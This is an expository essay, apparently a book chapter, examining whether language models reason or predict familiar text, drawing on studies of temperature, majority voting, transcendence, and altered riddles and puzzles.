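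The number of conversations that two parties could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. In this thought experiment, a large team goes through them all and keeps those in which the second party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record these conversations on tape. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the user then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

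Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. Yet the programmers could in principle make a table that passes a test of any fixed length, with sensible replies even to questions the examiner didn't ask. If the user requests a proof, the machine finds a match and copies the next line, just as it does for a greeting. It doesn't combine premises or base a conclusion on its grounds. So success on a finite test can't prove that a system meets Shanahan's standard or the basing standard. The machine would satisfy someone who wanted only reliable answers, but only for the hour that its table covers.

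Block argues that a machine's intelligence doesn't always belong to whoever built it. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own. In the lookup table, by contrast, every joke came from a member of the team. He compares this to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The majority argument in effect treats language models as this man and the writers of the training text as the grandmasters.

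*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects his diagnosis and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

No real language model could store a table of replies to every possible conversation, any more than it could store every sum of two twenty-digit numbers. A tester who draws questions at random from a range that large can therefore rule out a complete table, which a test score alone could not do. But the tester still won't know whether the model uses one general procedure or several partial rules that happen to cover most of the range.

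### Three hypotheses

The choice between reasoning and betting leaves out those partial rules, so comparing three hypotheses about how a model answers a given kind of question is more useful. One example is questions about which day of the week falls a certain number of days after another.

A model that relies on *stored answers* has seen the question or a close copy and reproduces what followed it. A model that relies on a *bundle of heuristics* has several partial rules, perhaps one for counting forward a few days and another for multiples of seven, and guesses when none applies. A model that uses a *general inference procedure* divides any number of days by seven and counts forward by the remainder.

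The hypotheses lead to different expectations when a tester changes the problem:

| Test | Stored answers | Bundle of heuristics | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers (1,000 days, not 3) | Fails unless the training text has that case | Succeeds where a rule applies, fails elsewhere | Succeeds |
| Changed rules (a week without Wednesdays) | Gives the ordinary answer | Succeeds where the old rules happen to fit | Succeeds if the procedure takes the rule from the question |
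| Longer problems (many shifts in a row) | Fails | Succeeds until one step falls outside every rule | Declines gradually through slips |
| Rare answers | Much worse than common ones | Worse if the rules favour common answers | No worse than common ones |
| Direction of errors | Towards the familiar answer | The same error on the same kind of problem | Scattered |

Failures under changed rules are the hardest to interpret. A program that always divides by seven has a general procedure for ordinary weeks, but it will fail if the week has six days. This failure shows that the program doesn't read the length of the week from the question, not that it was recalling answers.

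A model whose accuracy declines on longer problems may still be following a general procedure but carrying it out imperfectly. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete ten steps correctly about 90 percent of the time and a hundred steps only about 37 percent of the time. Accuracy that falls much faster than this, or that depends on which steps a problem contains rather than how many, is stronger evidence against a general procedure.

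Højer's ε and δ can make the comparison more exact. ε measures a model's sensitivity to logically irrelevant changes, and δ measures its uncertainty about valid conclusions. If the model has only stored answers, both should be small near familiar wording and large elsewhere. If it has heuristics, both should stay small over a wider range and rise sharply outside it. If it has a general procedure, both should stay small throughout.

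The boundary between the hypotheses is unclear because a large enough set of heuristics can be hard to distinguish from a procedure. That is a reason to choose test problems on which the two would give different answers, such as additions with long carries.

### How far guessing alone will go

A test score is evidence of reasoning only if it is higher than a system could get by guessing. For a multiple-choice test, we can calculate the guessing score from the number of options. For problems with open answers, people often assume that guessing would score close to zero.

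In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) found that giving a model many attempts can greatly improve its results. Earlier researchers had given a very small model, Pythia-160M, problems from MATH, a set of challenging mathematics problems. It solved 0.27 percent of them in one attempt, but with 10,000 attempts it reached the right answer at least once for 57 percent. This might suggest that the model had a hidden ability that a good checker could bring out.

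Yona and colleagues compared such results with a method that never looks at the question. They counted the answers in the training portion of MATH and listed them from the most common to the least. With k attempts, the method simply offers the first k answers on the list. On 128 test problems and with 1,000 attempts each, the method and the model Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the right answer among their attempts this often:

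| Source of the 1,000 attempts | Problems with a correct attempt |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 97% |
| Ten answers from the model, then 990 common answers | 91% |
| Common answers only | 73% |

To measure how much the model adds over guessing common answers, they subtract the guessing score from the model's score, then divide by the difference between a perfect score and the guessing score. For Llama this is (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or about 0.89, so it solves most of the problems that the common answers miss. All the Pythia models did worse than the list of common answers.

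Yona and colleagues also read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model reached the right answer, and in nine of them the reasoning was wrong. In one problem, two cyclists set out towards each other from 13 miles apart, and the question is how far the second has ridden when they meet. The model reached the correct answer, 5 miles, by writing that 10 = 4x and therefore x = 5. This answer is correct but unsound, and a training method that rewards only final answers would reinforce it.

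The comparison favours guessing because the list offers 1,000 different answers, whereas a model often repeats itself. A model can therefore lose to the list over 1,000 attempts and still do better on the first. But the list is a very crude bet, and a language model's statistical bet, which can take account of every word in the question, would do much better. Beating the list is therefore a minimum requirement, and a model could meet it with heuristics alone.

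### People match patterns too

These standards may seem to ask more of models than people can manage. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) make this objection in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, using an experiment on everyday judgements. The experiment used 433 short scenes, each with a missing word or phrase, and asked 142 people and 46 language models to choose the likelier of two completions. In one scene, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and participants choose whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali.

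People chose correctly 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Details that should not matter affected their accuracy. They were right 64 percent of the time about directions relative to a distant place such as Chicago, but only 58 percent of the time for nearby things such as a painting. The effect was larger in scenes where something is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. When it was coffee, 79 percent of people correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1 percent did when it was stew.

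The models tended to be less accurate on the same kinds of scene as people. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, Studdiford and Lupyan found a correlation of 0.89 between people's accuracy and that of the closest-matching model, a 12-billion-weight member of Google's Gemma 4 family. A second group of people retried the questions they had got wrong, and their errors tended to recur, so inattention does not fully explain them.

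The stew result may partly reflect how people read stories. If someone mentions a stove, we assume it matters, and stew is usually cooked on one. A participant who pictured the stew being heated may have reasoned correctly about a slightly different scene. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their problems are somewhat ambiguous. Even so, the difference between the coffee and stew results shows that people used what they know about each, not only the stated positions.

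Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. Some heads responded more to changes of content, such as replacing the painting with a mountain, and others more to changes of structure, such as replacing north with south. When the researchers switched off the content-sensitive heads in the Gemma model, its answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Switching off the structure-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. The same pattern appeared across 15 models.

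But these models resemble people partly by making the same mistakes, so the result mainly explains those mistakes and is weaker evidence about how the models get answers right. Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90 and 87 percent and resembled people less because they avoided many of the human errors. The researchers couldn't examine the internals of these two models in the same way, and they leave open whether the two represent such scenes more abstractly.

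Studdiford and Lupyan argue that if content-sensitive errors meant that a system doesn't reason, we would have to say the same of people, who also let content sway them in formal logic. That is a good reply to anyone who treats a single such error as proof that a model never reasons. It shows that people often don't follow a procedure either, but it doesn't weaken the contrast between following a procedure and matching a pattern, which the researchers themselves needed to sort the attention heads.

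People can sometimes do better when they try. In earlier work by Lupyan, people who could state the rule for even numbers sometimes called 798 odd, and many who classified it correctly still thought it "less even" than 400. But anyone who stops to apply the rule will see that 798 ends in an 8 and is as even as 400. Studdiford and Lupyan grant that people can also step back and notice their mistakes about Ali and the painting.

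## How common patterns in data turn into accurate answers

The people who write a model's training text make mistakes, and a program that imitated them exactly would make the same mistakes just as often. So if a model is right more often than the text it learned from, something must improve the answers. The temperature setting can do this by making a fairly common right answer almost certain.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

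Suppose a model answers a question with a single token, and gives the right answer a probability of 30 percent and each of ten wrong answers 7 percent. At a temperature of 1, the model is right 30 percent of the time. At any other temperature τ, the softmax formula from the first section in effect raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5 the power is 2, so the right answer's 0.3 becomes 0.3² = 0.09 and each wrong answer's 0.07 becomes 0.07² = 0.0049. After rescaling, the right answer has a probability of 0.09/(0.09 + 10 × 0.0049), or about 65 percent. At τ = 0.25 the power is 4, and the model is right about 97 percent of the time.

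Now suppose many writers make the same mistake. The right answer still has 30 percent, but that mistake has 40 percent and ten other mistakes have 3 percent each.

| Temperature | Right answer, scattered errors | Right answer, one shared error | The shared error itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 35% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 24% | 76% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 5% | 95% |

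As the temperature falls from 1, the right answer at first becomes slightly more likely, because the ten minor errors almost disappear. Below about 0.34, the model gives the right answer less often than at 1, and near zero it almost always gives the shared error.

On a single question, the right answer only has to be more common than any one wrong answer. In the first case, the model ends up right even though 70 percent of the probability is on wrong answers, so "majority" is a slightly misleading name for what the argument needs.

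For answers longer than one token, developers can sample many complete answers and take the most frequent, a method called self-consistency. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes a guarantee for such votes. If there are m possible answers and the most frequent one leads the next by a margin γ, a vote among K independent samples returns it with a probability of at least

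1 − (m − 1) · exp(−Kγ²/2)

With the scattered errors, m is 11 and γ is 0.23, so 200 samples are enough to guarantee with 95 percent probability that the vote returns the model's most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is right. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that the vote returns the right one falls towards zero as the number of samples increases. Reinforcement learning may also work partly by sharpening a distribution, though it can reward answers for being right and not just for being common.

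### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result about voting and truth in 1785. In the modern version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, a group chooses between a right and a wrong option by majority vote. Each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises toward 1 as the group grows.

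List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate that if each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a group of 51 is right about 93 percent of the time and a group of 101 about 98 percent. They also note that grouping voters lowers accuracy just as strongly when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the group of 51 is right about 7 percent of the time.

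Most questions put to a language model have more than two possible answers. List and Goodin extended the theorem to choices among several options, where the option with the most votes wins. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. For example, if voters choose the right option with a probability of 35 percent and four wrong ones with 20, 15, 15 and 15 percent, then 101 voters pick the right one about 97 percent of the time. The scattered-errors example works the same way. When the lead is narrow, a reliable result takes far more voters. If the probabilities are 34 percent for the right option and 33 percent for each of two wrong ones, even 1,001 voters give the right option an outright win only 49 percent of the time.

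The weak point is independence. Voters who never meet can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading evidence, and writers on the web often repeat each other or a common source. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If N voters are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' being right, the variance of the proportion who are right is

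p(1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

This variance approaches zero as N grows if ρ is zero, but if ρ is positive it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, the variance for 1/ρ independent voters. With a correlation of 0.2, a million voters give about the same variance as five independent ones.

Shared errors also weaken the inference from sound text to sound outputs. Suppose many writers answer 100 yes-or-no questions and are right 60 percent of the time on average. If they are right 60 percent of the time on every question, the majority answer is right on all 100. But they might be right 95 percent of the time on 40 of the questions and about 37 percent of the time on the other 60. The average is still 60 percent, but the majority answer is now right on only 40 questions, while a typical writer is right on about 60. Most of the text can therefore be correct even when the most common answer to most questions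 is wrong.

Language models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, although on 98.4 percent of the questions at least one model was right. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because nobody knows in advance which model will be best. Some agreement on wrong options would also occur by chance, because each question has only a few options.

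*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that when models judge the outputs of other models, the errors of judges from different companies are about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. This result is only indirect evidence about training text, because it concerns models and not the people who write web pages. Still, overlapping training text is one plausible reason why models from different companies make the same mistakes. We should expect the most trouble with popular misconceptions, such as those in the TruthfulQA benchmark.

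### Models that outperform their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can beat everyone it learned from. They define transcendence as a model's getting a higher average score on a test than its best single source. In their mathematical setting, a source picked at random answers each training question, and every source is equally likely to be picked. A perfect learner then reproduces the average of the sources' probabilities:

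f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

Here k is the number of sources and fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that source i gives answer y to question x. At a temperature of 1, this model's expected score is the average of its sources' scores, so it cannot exceed the best source's score. If one source scores 50 percent and the other 70, the model's expected score is 60 percent.

Lowering the temperature can remove this limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when a model that always chose the most likely answer would beat the best source. For example, suppose that two sources each give the right answer 40 percent of the time, and that the rest of the time each gives its own wrong answer, different from the other's. When their answers are averaged, the right answer has a probability of 40 percent and each wrong answer has 30 percent, so a model trained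 on both sources is almost always right at a temperature near zero.

Even a single person can be a good enough source if they know the right answer but sometimes choose at random, since the random choices scatter across the options. In a crowd, only some people need to know the answer. If one source in ten knows the answer to a ten-option question and the other nine guess, the right option gets 19 percent of the answers and each wrong one gets 9 percent. The right answer can therefore be the most common one even when most of the relevant text is not sound.

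To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small models, with 50 million weights each, on games from Lichess, a free online chess site. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300 and a third from those rated up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without access to the board, the rules or the ratings. The researchers then had the models play Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels. A model lost if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts.

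At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. The researchers also used Stockfish to estimate how much the lower temperature improved the 1000 model's chance of winning at each move. The average gain over a temperature of 1 was only about 2 percentage points, but in some positions it was more than 5. This fits the idea that weak players mostly make reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, each in a different way, so pooling their games removes the blunders.

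The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that the same relation doesn't hold between a player rated 1500 and a stronger one. Better players' remaining mistakes come from things that most of them miss, so a vote can't correct them. The researchers found that moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher ceilings. This gives their explanation some support, but better players might also vary less because they agree on good moves. A limit on what such a small network can learn without seeing the board could also explain why the model did not surpass its sources.

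Voting does not fully explain the successful models either. After about 15 moves, nearly every chess position is new, so the training data usually contains no moves from that exact position to count. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their theory and the experiment, but argue that the model groups similar positions internally. In their map of its internal states, positions with similar prospects lie near each other. If the model does group positions this way, voting explains why the blunders disappear, but the model must also work out which positions are alike, and the theory assumes that it can.

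Lowering the temperature also improved accuracy when the researchers tested language models on questions about Wikipedia passages. But they caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could, or that low temperatures lead to new abstract reasoning.

### Questions that no source could answer

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform its sources: denoising, selection and generalization. To control exactly what each source knew, they built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. One such fact is that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. They then created simulated experts, gave each some true facts and some false ones, and had them write simple paragraphs. Finally, they trained a language model on these paragraphs and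 had it complete sentences about the world.

The chess experiment is an example of *denoising*. All the experts write about everything and make their own mistakes, which sampling at a low temperature filters out. With 100 experts who each had only 20 percent of the facts right, the model got more than 80 percent right at a temperature of zero, but was only about as accurate as the experts at a temperature of 1.

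*Selection* relies on people writing more about what they know. A lawyer and a cryptographer who are always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's would each score 50 percent on a test that covers both fields equally. If 90 percent of the text about each field comes from its expert, a model that merely imitates the text would score 90 percent, even at a temperature of 1. The proof by Zhang and colleagues does not apply here because it assumes that every source is equally likely to answer every question.

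Selection can overcome even a shared error if the people who make it write little about the subject. In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas, made each expert more accurate in some than in others, and varied how closely the experts kept to their own areas. The model's accuracy rose as the experts kept closer to their areas. With enough experts, the model was almost perfect, though each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts. But the researchers seem to have drawn each expert's errors separately, so the experiment is better evidence about specialised sources than about correcting widespread misconceptions.

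*Generalization* concerns questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know who wrote a film's screenplay and another which award that writer received, but neither can name the award that the film's screenwriter received. In training, the model saw each fact separately, along with 80,000 two-step answers for which a single expert knew both facts. The test questions combined facts from different experts, and none appeared in the training data.

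The model, which had about a billion weights, completed almost all the single facts correctly but only 34 percent of the new combinations. The better of two shortcuts scored 20 percent by skipping the first step and giving the most common answer of the right type for the second, such as the most frequent award. With the correction for guessing from the previous section, 34 percent becomes (0.34 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 0.18. Rewording the paragraphs in several ways raised the score to 37 percent. When the model could write the screenwriter's name before the award, it scored over 60 percent.

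Abreu and colleagues suggest why training might lead a model to combine facts. A model that stores every two-step answer needs one entry per answer, while a model that applies the same lookup twice needs only the single facts and a way to chain them. Once the training data has more two-step answers than single facts, the second method is simpler, so training that favors simple solutions will produce it. The experiment had 80,000 two-step answers and 54,500 facts. The model's low score suggests that this explanation holds only in part, although its accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added two-step examples.

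Denoising and selection both require that the training data cover the test question, since otherwise there are no answers to vote on and no expert's answer to select. Generalization does not require this, so it is the only one of the three that goes beyond voting. Writing down the screenwriter's name makes the task easier because, as Abreu and colleagues point out, each half is then a question that some expert has already answered. The model still has to take the name from the first half and use it in the second, which no text about that film and that award did. It may have learned only a narrow procedure for questions in this format, but counting answers in the training text would not produce the result.

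### When right and wrong are equally common

If common patterns alone explained accurate answers, a model trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions should prefer neither. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a single-author preprint, by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. The current version of the preprint withdraws some of his earlier claims.

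The main training set had 5,000 problems in arithmetic and algebra, each with one correct and one incorrect worked solution. In one version, the errors were random. In another, the errors for each type of problem all followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

An obvious way to measure a preference is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution, but this is misleading. Suppose that an error could take ten forms and that the model can't tell which one the training set contains. If it simply matches the frequencies, it gives the correct solution 50 percent and each wrong form 5 percent. The correct solution wins every comparison although the model puts as much probability on error as on truth. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong solutions that his program could have generated:

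share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A model that only matches the frequencies has a share of exactly 50 percent, however many forms the error can take. The models had these shares:

| Model size (weights) | Random errors | One consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

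The largest of these models preferred correct solutions to random errors by 9 points, and a separate training set gave almost the same result, 59.4 percent. The figures for the smaller models are low because these models spread some of their probability over wrong solutions that never occur in training, not because they prefer errors. No model preferred correct solutions to ones that followed the consistent false rule. The figures in that comparison are slightly under 50 percent mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to be more probable.

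Comparing with one wrong solution would have given the largest model 77.6 percent instead of 59.0, which exaggerates its preference for the truth. The splitting that causes this exaggeration also helps a model answer correctly at a low temperature. In the example with ten forms, a model with no preference at all would answer correctly at a temperature near zero.

A difference in frequency cannot explain the 9 points. A likely explanation is that the model can learn the method that leads from a problem to its correct solution, but has to memorise random errors one by one. On this account, half the training text shares a method and the other half has none, so the correct method is the most common procedure even though correct answers are no more common than wrong ones. But the model learns a false method just as well if it is equally regular. When Krestnikov made the false rule more common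 than the correct one, by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs. At 80 to 20, it did so in 90 percent. In one exception to the result for consistent rules, the largest model gave correct solutions a share of 55.6 percent against a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

Krestnikov originally argued that training favours truth because a true system takes less information to store than a jumble of errors. His evidence was that when he replaced one false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, the correct solution's success in pairwise comparisons rose from 47 to 79 percent. But the correct solution's share of the probability was 47.9 percent with one rule and 47.8 with two, so the apparent gain came from the model dividing the same probability among more wrong solutions.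 The share also did not rise in another experiment, where he made a false rule progressively longer. He now treats compression as a motivation for the work, not as a mechanism he has demonstrated.

In a further experiment, Krestnikov scored the correct solution against the same set of about 17 possible wrong ones per problem, and varied only how the errors in the training set were chosen from that set. In one version, the choice was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error, a pattern that a model can learn. For models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, tested on problems outside the training data, the share was between 54 and 57 percent with random errors and between 43 and 45 percent with the learnable pattern.

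A share below 50 percent doesn't mean that the models gave the false answer selected by the pattern more probability than the correct one. When Krestnikov compared only these two answers, the correct one still had about 65 percent of the probability in a model with 474 million weights. The models may only have become less confident in the correct solution, which he could not distinguish from a shift towards the false pattern. The two training sets also contained different problems, so the models may have learned the arithmetic better from one than from the other.

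## Problems whose familiar answer is wrong

On most questions, the most likely continuation is also the right answer, so betting and working the answer out produce the same text. To tell them apart, a tester needs problems where they give different answers, and the easiest way to make one is to change a well-known problem slightly. In one popular riddle, a basket holds six eggs and six people each take one, but one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg in it. If only five people take an egg, the question looks almost the same, but one egg is left simply because six minus five is one.

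If the bet account is right, a model's errors on altered questions should tend to be the familiar answer. A lower score alone is weaker evidence, because a model might find altered questions harder for many reasons. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 altered riddles right. If one gives the old answer in 36 of its 40 errors and the other in only 4, the first seems to be betting on familiar text, while the second has some other problem, perhaps with subtraction.

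### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini and colleagues took 30 riddles from the internet, including the one about the eggs, and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. They put all 60 questions to nine models ten times each, which gave 5,400 responses. The prompt asked for one definitive answer to a "word problem" and a one-sentence explanation, and didn't mention riddles. They also gave 100 adults six questions each, three with a trick and three without.

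The models answered 84.9 percent of the original riddles correctly, but only 50.7 percent of the altered versions. People did better on the altered versions, with 80.5 percent correct compared with 50.5 percent on the originals. In 90.8 percent of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model had applied a trick where none was needed. When people got an original riddle wrong, they had taken it too literally 57.6 percent of the time.

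The 90.8 percent figure is less informative than it looks, because the literal answer to an altered riddle is usually obvious and there are few ways to get it wrong except by looking for a trick. It is more useful to compare how often each group used a trick at all. On altered riddles, the models did so in 49.7 percent of their answers and people in 11.6 percent. On the genuine riddles, the models used tricks in 82.7 percent of their answers, so the changed words did have some effect on them.

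The researchers counted any non-literal reading as a trick, not only the one from the original riddle. A model that invents a new trick for the altered question is applying a method that suits most riddles to a question that doesn't need it. A bundle of heuristics explains this better than stored answers do.

Memory did play a part, though. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The last column of this table gives the share of the 30 riddles that each model completed almost exactly:

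| Model | Riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Riddles recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
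| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

When a model could recite a riddle better, it was more likely to solve that riddle but less likely to solve an altered version of it. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. This would change a 50 percent chance of success to 59 percent on the original and 43 percent on the altered version. We would expect this pattern if the model were retrieving the familiar answer, whereas a model that was simply weak at puzzles would do badly on both versions.

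Gemini 3.1 Pro's results complicate this account. It recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but answered 86 percent of the altered ones correctly, while Opus answered 34.6 percent correctly. So a model can recite a riddle from memory and still answer correctly when the question is changed.

Fascendini and colleagues say that no model ran with extended reasoning switched on, which is the study's main limitation. But they describe switching it off only for Qwen and used default settings for the other models. If Gemini 3.1 Pro does some hidden thinking by default, that could explain part of its lead. Either way, the averages are for models answering more or less immediately, while the human participants had as long as they liked.

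The comparison with people has another weakness. The models had often memorised the original riddles, but few of the participants seem to have known them, and the researchers excluded the eight answers where they did. Someone who had heard the egg riddle the day before might also say that the fifth person took the basket.

### Second readings and apparent misprints

Some of the altered riddles still allow a trick answer. If a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, his horse could be called Sunday. Fascendini and colleagues noticed this while marking and accepted such answers if they resolved the problem logically. Their conclusions were the same when they accepted only one answer per question. But a list of accepted answers can't include every defensible one. In one altered riddle, the options are a room of nothing, an assassin and a lion that hasn't eaten in three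 days. The expected answer is the room of nothing, though someone could object that the room has no air.

A more interesting defence is that the model treats the change as a misprint. People often misremember riddles, and a helpful assistant might reasonably answer the question they meant to ask. *PHANTOM RECALL*, which tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles, includes a case where this seems plausible. In the original puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random and walk along the edges. They avoid a collision only if all three go in the same direction, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide.

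GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. One of them said it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The original wording is odd, since nobody can pick at random from a single option, and a user who had made a slip would be glad of that reply. The other two made the same substitution without mentioning it, so we can't tell from their replies whether they noticed the wording.

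The defence doesn't work for every item. In the original puzzle about the lions, they haven't eaten for three years and are therefore dead. *PHANTOM RECALL* also includes a version that changes three years to three days. A model still chose the lions' room, explaining that after three days without food they would be dead or too weak to be a threat. The model had repeated the number correctly, so it had not assumed a misprint, and it justified the old answer with a false claim about lions.

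*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports a similar case with Fibonacci's rabbits, a puzzle about how fast a population grows from a single pair. The altered version made the pair "permanently infertile". A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population would stay the same. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, assumed that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. The phrase "permanently infertile" is unlikely to be a typing mistake. When a change left several plausible answers, the researchers added an instruction such as "find the simplest valid solution", a sensible precaution for such tests.

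### Improbable answers to simple tasks

Unlike riddles, ciphers leave no room for argument about what a question means. In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The message has only one correct decoding, even if the decoded sentence is strange.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, tested GPT-4 on this cipher. It decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13 percent when it was improbable. The cipher was one of 11 tasks they gave five models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97 percent of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53 percent if it was not.

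GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the input was, though less than on how probable the output was. It correctly encoded 21 percent of probable sentences and 11 percent of improbable ones. It did better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, scoring 42 percent with the most common variant of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23 percent with a rare variant.

McCoy and colleagues did not just collect failures. They worked out in advance what kind of failure to expect from a system trained to predict internet text, and they used Bayes' rule to do it. For an input x and a possible output y,

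P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) · P(y)

The first factor measures how well y fits the input, and the second how common y is as text. If a solver decodes perfectly, P(x | y) is zero for every wrong sentence, so the frequency of the right one makes no difference. If the decoding is uncertain, frequency can make a large difference. Suppose a message really says "Stag here!" and the model's reading of the letters favours "Stag" over "Stay" by 5 to 1. If "Stay" is 20 times as common in that position, the combined odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "Stay", and the model will get the word wrong 80 percent of the time at a temperature of 1.

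This calculation helps distinguish a model that is biased from one that has no way to solve the problem. The model in the example does read the letters, but its bias toward common text outweighs what it reads. The 13 percent also suggests a bias, because a model that ignored the cipher and guessed likely sentences would almost never produce an improbable sentence word for word. GPT-4 must therefore have had some way of decoding, though an unreliable one.

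That still leaves open whether GPT-4 had a general procedure. It might have learned how common words look when their letters are shifted by 13 places, since that shift appears in internet text more than 100 times as often as a shift of 12. A procedure that used the shift size given in the question would work equally well for both, but GPT-4 did well with 13 and poorly with 12, which suggests it relied on a heuristic tied to the familiar shift.

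McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models can't do them. They used plain prompts for most of the experiments, though they knew that a chain of thought can raise accuracy substantially. Comparisons are still fair when both tasks use the same prompt, but the figures are poor estimates of the best that GPT-4 could do, let alone later models.

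### The same puzzle in new words

GSM-Symbolic, a well-known test from 2024, changes the numbers in school math word problems and adds irrelevant information. Both changes lower the scores of common models. This is good evidence that the models depend on familiar versions of the problems, but lower scores don't show whether the errors tend toward the familiar answers. An irrelevant sentence can also make a problem harder for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

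In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by making the altered problems easier. They edited 97 well-known puzzles so that each answer became obvious. One puzzle concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. But with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can all become maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one.

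Every model did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3 to 19.6 percent. Reasoning models fell less. OpenAI's o1 went from 86.7 to 59.8 percent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8 to 62.9 and OpenAI's o3 from 87.6 to 74.2. Four people marked the answers by hand.

They also looked for leftovers from the original solutions, such as assumptions or steps that no longer applied, and found them in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. In 22 of these, o1 gave almost exactly the original puzzle's solution and got the wrong answer. In 6 it reached the right answer anyway, as it did with the chameleons. It began the standard proof that the chameleons can't all become one colour, found that the numbers no longer produced a contradiction, and concluded that they can. But the absence of that contradiction doesn't prove that they can. The answer is correct but the reasoning is unsound, and a test that marked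 only final answers would have missed the problem.

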